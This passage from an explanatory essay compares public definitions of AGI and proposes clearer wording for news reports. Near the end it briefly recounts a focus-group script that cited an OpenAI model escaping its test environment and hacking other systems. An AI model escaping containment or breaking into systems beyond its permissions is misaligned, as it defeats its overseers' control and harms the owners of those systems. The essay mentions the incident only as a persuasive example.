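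Statistics about code can mislead in another way. A reader who learns that AI writes "80% of the code" at a company may think that AI does 80% of the work of building its successor. The figure counts code added to the company's files, and leaves out choosing the experiments and judging the results. Similarly, a typist who types every word of a novel hasn't written 100% of the book. (AI does much more than type, of course, since it also works out what the code should be.)

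### Three attempts at public explanation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Keep the Future Human* for general readers. He treats AGI as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, which are close to the three qualities that Morris and colleagues rate separately. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy but very little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one kind of task. A chatbot that waits for instructions may be general and quite capable but not very autonomous.

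Aguirre also divides general-purpose AI into grades. The examples are his and are now well behind the best models.

| Grade | Related term | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Weak AGI | Tasks at the average human level, sometimes better | o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | Partial AGI | Most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with extra tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
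| Superhuman | Full AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, autonomously and with efficient learning | None |
| Highly superhuman | Superintelligence | Far more than people can do, even when experts combine their knowledge | None |

Of the three explanations, Aguirre's is the clearest about why capable AI might still fall short of AGI. Readers can also check his definition against ordinary life. If someone does their job mainly by computer or phone, Aguirre writes, full AGI could do it at least as well.

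The grades are inexact. The table puts human-competitive AI at the "average human level", but the text of *Keep the Future Human* puts it at the level of a typical professional. These standards are very different for a task like reading an X-ray. Aguirre's picture of full AGI as ten brilliant people combined into one is easy to imagine, but it makes AGI sound like a person. The word "autonomy" may have the same effect, because stories about AI tend to mix acting independently with having feelings, which *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) tries to separate.

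IBM's explainer begins by defining AGI simply, as a "hypothetical stage" at which an AI system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". It then distinguishes between AGI, strong AI and superintelligence. According to Bergmann and Downie, people confuse the first two because they usually assume that general intelligence requires or produces consciousness. The explainer gives eight kinds of definition, with an objection to most of them. The objection to the human-level kind is "which tasks? Which people?"

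Readers who stop after the first paragraph won't reach that question, and the paragraph doesn't answer it. Bitkom's *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026), a policy paper from Germany's digital industry association, likewise doesn't say which humans it means when it defines AGI as AI that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". IBM's eight kinds of definition also leave out self-improvement. Bergmann and Downie updated the page in July 2026 but still illustrate the limits of language models with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The page explains the disagreement well but would give a newcomer a poor idea of what AI can do now.

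The third explanation is a glossary by AISafety.info. It gives separate names to events that people often call AGI, including human-level AI, transformative AI and seed AI. According to the glossary, a seed AI might not be an AGI at first, and AI's abilities will probably stay uneven.

The t-AGI framework, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, grades a system by how long its tasks would take a person. A "1-second AGI" can do most things a person can do in a second, such as recognising an object in a picture. A "1-month AGI" can do month-long projects, such as developing a new app. This scale is helpful because most people have a much better feel for a month's work than for a benchmark score. But it doesn't show how long the machine takes or how often someone has to correct it.

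The glossary's weakness is its length. It has more than ten terms, several of which overlap, and it gives little idea of which ones describe existing systems. It suits readers who have already met these words and want to tell them apart.

### Model explanations for each family

An explanation of about sixty words is short enough for a news report but long enough to prevent the worst misunderstandings. The human-level version could be:

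Some researchers use AGI to mean a computer program that can handle every kind of mental task, including remembering and learning new things, at least as well as a well-educated adult. It might have no feelings, and it would probably be far better than people at some tasks. Nobody has yet shown that any program meets this standard.

This leaves out the tests and the rules about tools, which could determine whether a program meets the standard for memory. It also doesn't cover whether the program could do a job.

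For the capability-based family, the explanation could concern work:

AGI can mean AI that does most computer-based work, such as bookkeeping and programming, at least as well as the people paid to do it, with little supervision. AI could reach this point before many companies used it, so most jobs might still exist when it did. As of late 2026, people still have to check and correct much of AI's office work.

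This version leaves out physical work, how to measure "most", and whether the AI may cost more than a worker. It also doesn't cover definitions based on learning, such as Chollet's. A better way to explain those is to describe how quickly a machine can learn a game it has never seen.

The self-improvement version has to explain what the work consists of:

By some definitions, an AI is an AGI once it can develop a better AI without human help. It would have to choose experiments, write code, train the new system and check the results, as an AI company's staff do now. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, but people still direct the research.

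The self-improvement explanation leaves out whether progress would speed up afterwards, which is the main reason many people care about this milestone. A sentence on that would have to convey the uncertainty, for example: "AI might then improve much faster, unless chip shortages or harder problems slowed it down." The explanation also omits that such a system could be poor at tasks unrelated to research.

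### Facts that a public statement should give

Most of these misreadings begin where a statement leaves something out and the audience has to guess. A public statement about AGI should give four facts:

- **Comparator:** whose performance the system matches or beats, such as that of typical adults, working professionals or the best experts.
- **Tasks:** what it can do, preferably with one thing it still can't do.
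- **Supervision:** how much it does before a person has to guide it or correct a mistake.
- **Stage:** whether the system merely exists, people are using it, or it has already changed society, the three stages in RAND's report.

People outside the field may take "human-level" to mean a complete artificial person unless an explanation says which people the system is compared with and on which tasks. The explanation should also say how much supervision the system needs, because this separates an AI that helps researchers from one that could replace them. Stating whether the system is still in the laboratory or already in use helps keep readers from mistaking a research result for mass unemployment.

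Suppose an invented company, Lowfield, tests a new model on 300 bookkeeping tasks. Independent accountants compare its work with that of clerks who have two years' experience, and prefer the model's work in 62% of cases. Lowfield's staff correct the model's mistakes before the accountants see the results. The company hasn't released the model. A newspaper might write:

> Lowfield achieves AGI as new AI outperforms humans at office work

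Nearly every part of this is misleading. "Humans" were clerks near the start of their careers, and "office work" was bookkeeping. The headline gives the model credit for work that people had corrected. It also reports AGI as a fact without a definition, and gives no hint that nobody outside the company can use the system. A better headline would be:

> AI beats junior clerks at bookkeeping in company trial, with staff fixing its mistakes

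The first sentence of the article could add that Lowfield hasn't released the model. If the company calls the model AGI, the article should attribute that claim to the company and give its definition. The new headline is only three words longer and arguably more interesting to people who keep accounts. It would also lead more readers to ask how the model would have done without the corrections.

### Whether precision loses the audience

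Precise explanations of AGI are harder to get across. People skim headlines, and a speaker who begins with percentiles and exceptions may lose the audience's attention before reaching the point. "AGI is coming" is also easier to repeat than any of the sample explanations.

Recent work on communicating AI risk suggests that audiences respond well to concrete facts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about the most severe risks won't build a public movement. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans, who reacted to messages about AI risk as they heard them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For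 the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems. This had a "sizable persuasive effect".

The result supports telling people what a particular system did, but it isn't a test of definitions. Engagious measured whether people found a message persuasive, and someone can be persuaded without understanding. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. A vivid example can also hold an audience's attention while giving them the wrong picture. This one reminded participants of *Terminator* and *2001*, although the new script had itself mentioned Hollywood.

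The objection is strongest against technical detail, which a short statement can usually omit. Bryson Gillette described Expert-level AI to its 2,000 respondents through examples such as diagnosing illnesses as well as specialist doctors and running research projects without human guidance. The description gives the comparator, the tasks and the degree of supervision in everyday words, without percentages. It is too long for a headline but would fit in an article. When there is room for only one fact, the task is usually the best choice because it can be stated with its comparator, as in "beats junior clerks at bookkeeping".

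Vague claims about AGI can also hold people's attention by misleading them. Many people might share a headline, for example, because they wrongly think a conscious machine has taken over an office. Some critics believe that companies benefit from this kind of confusion. A speaker who gains attention with a loose claim may find the audience harder to convince later, when a more capable system arrives.

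A newspaper could measure the trade-off cheaply by showing half its readers the short headline and half the precise one. It could count how many in each group open the article, then ask both groups whether the system has feelings, needs supervision or has replaced anyone.
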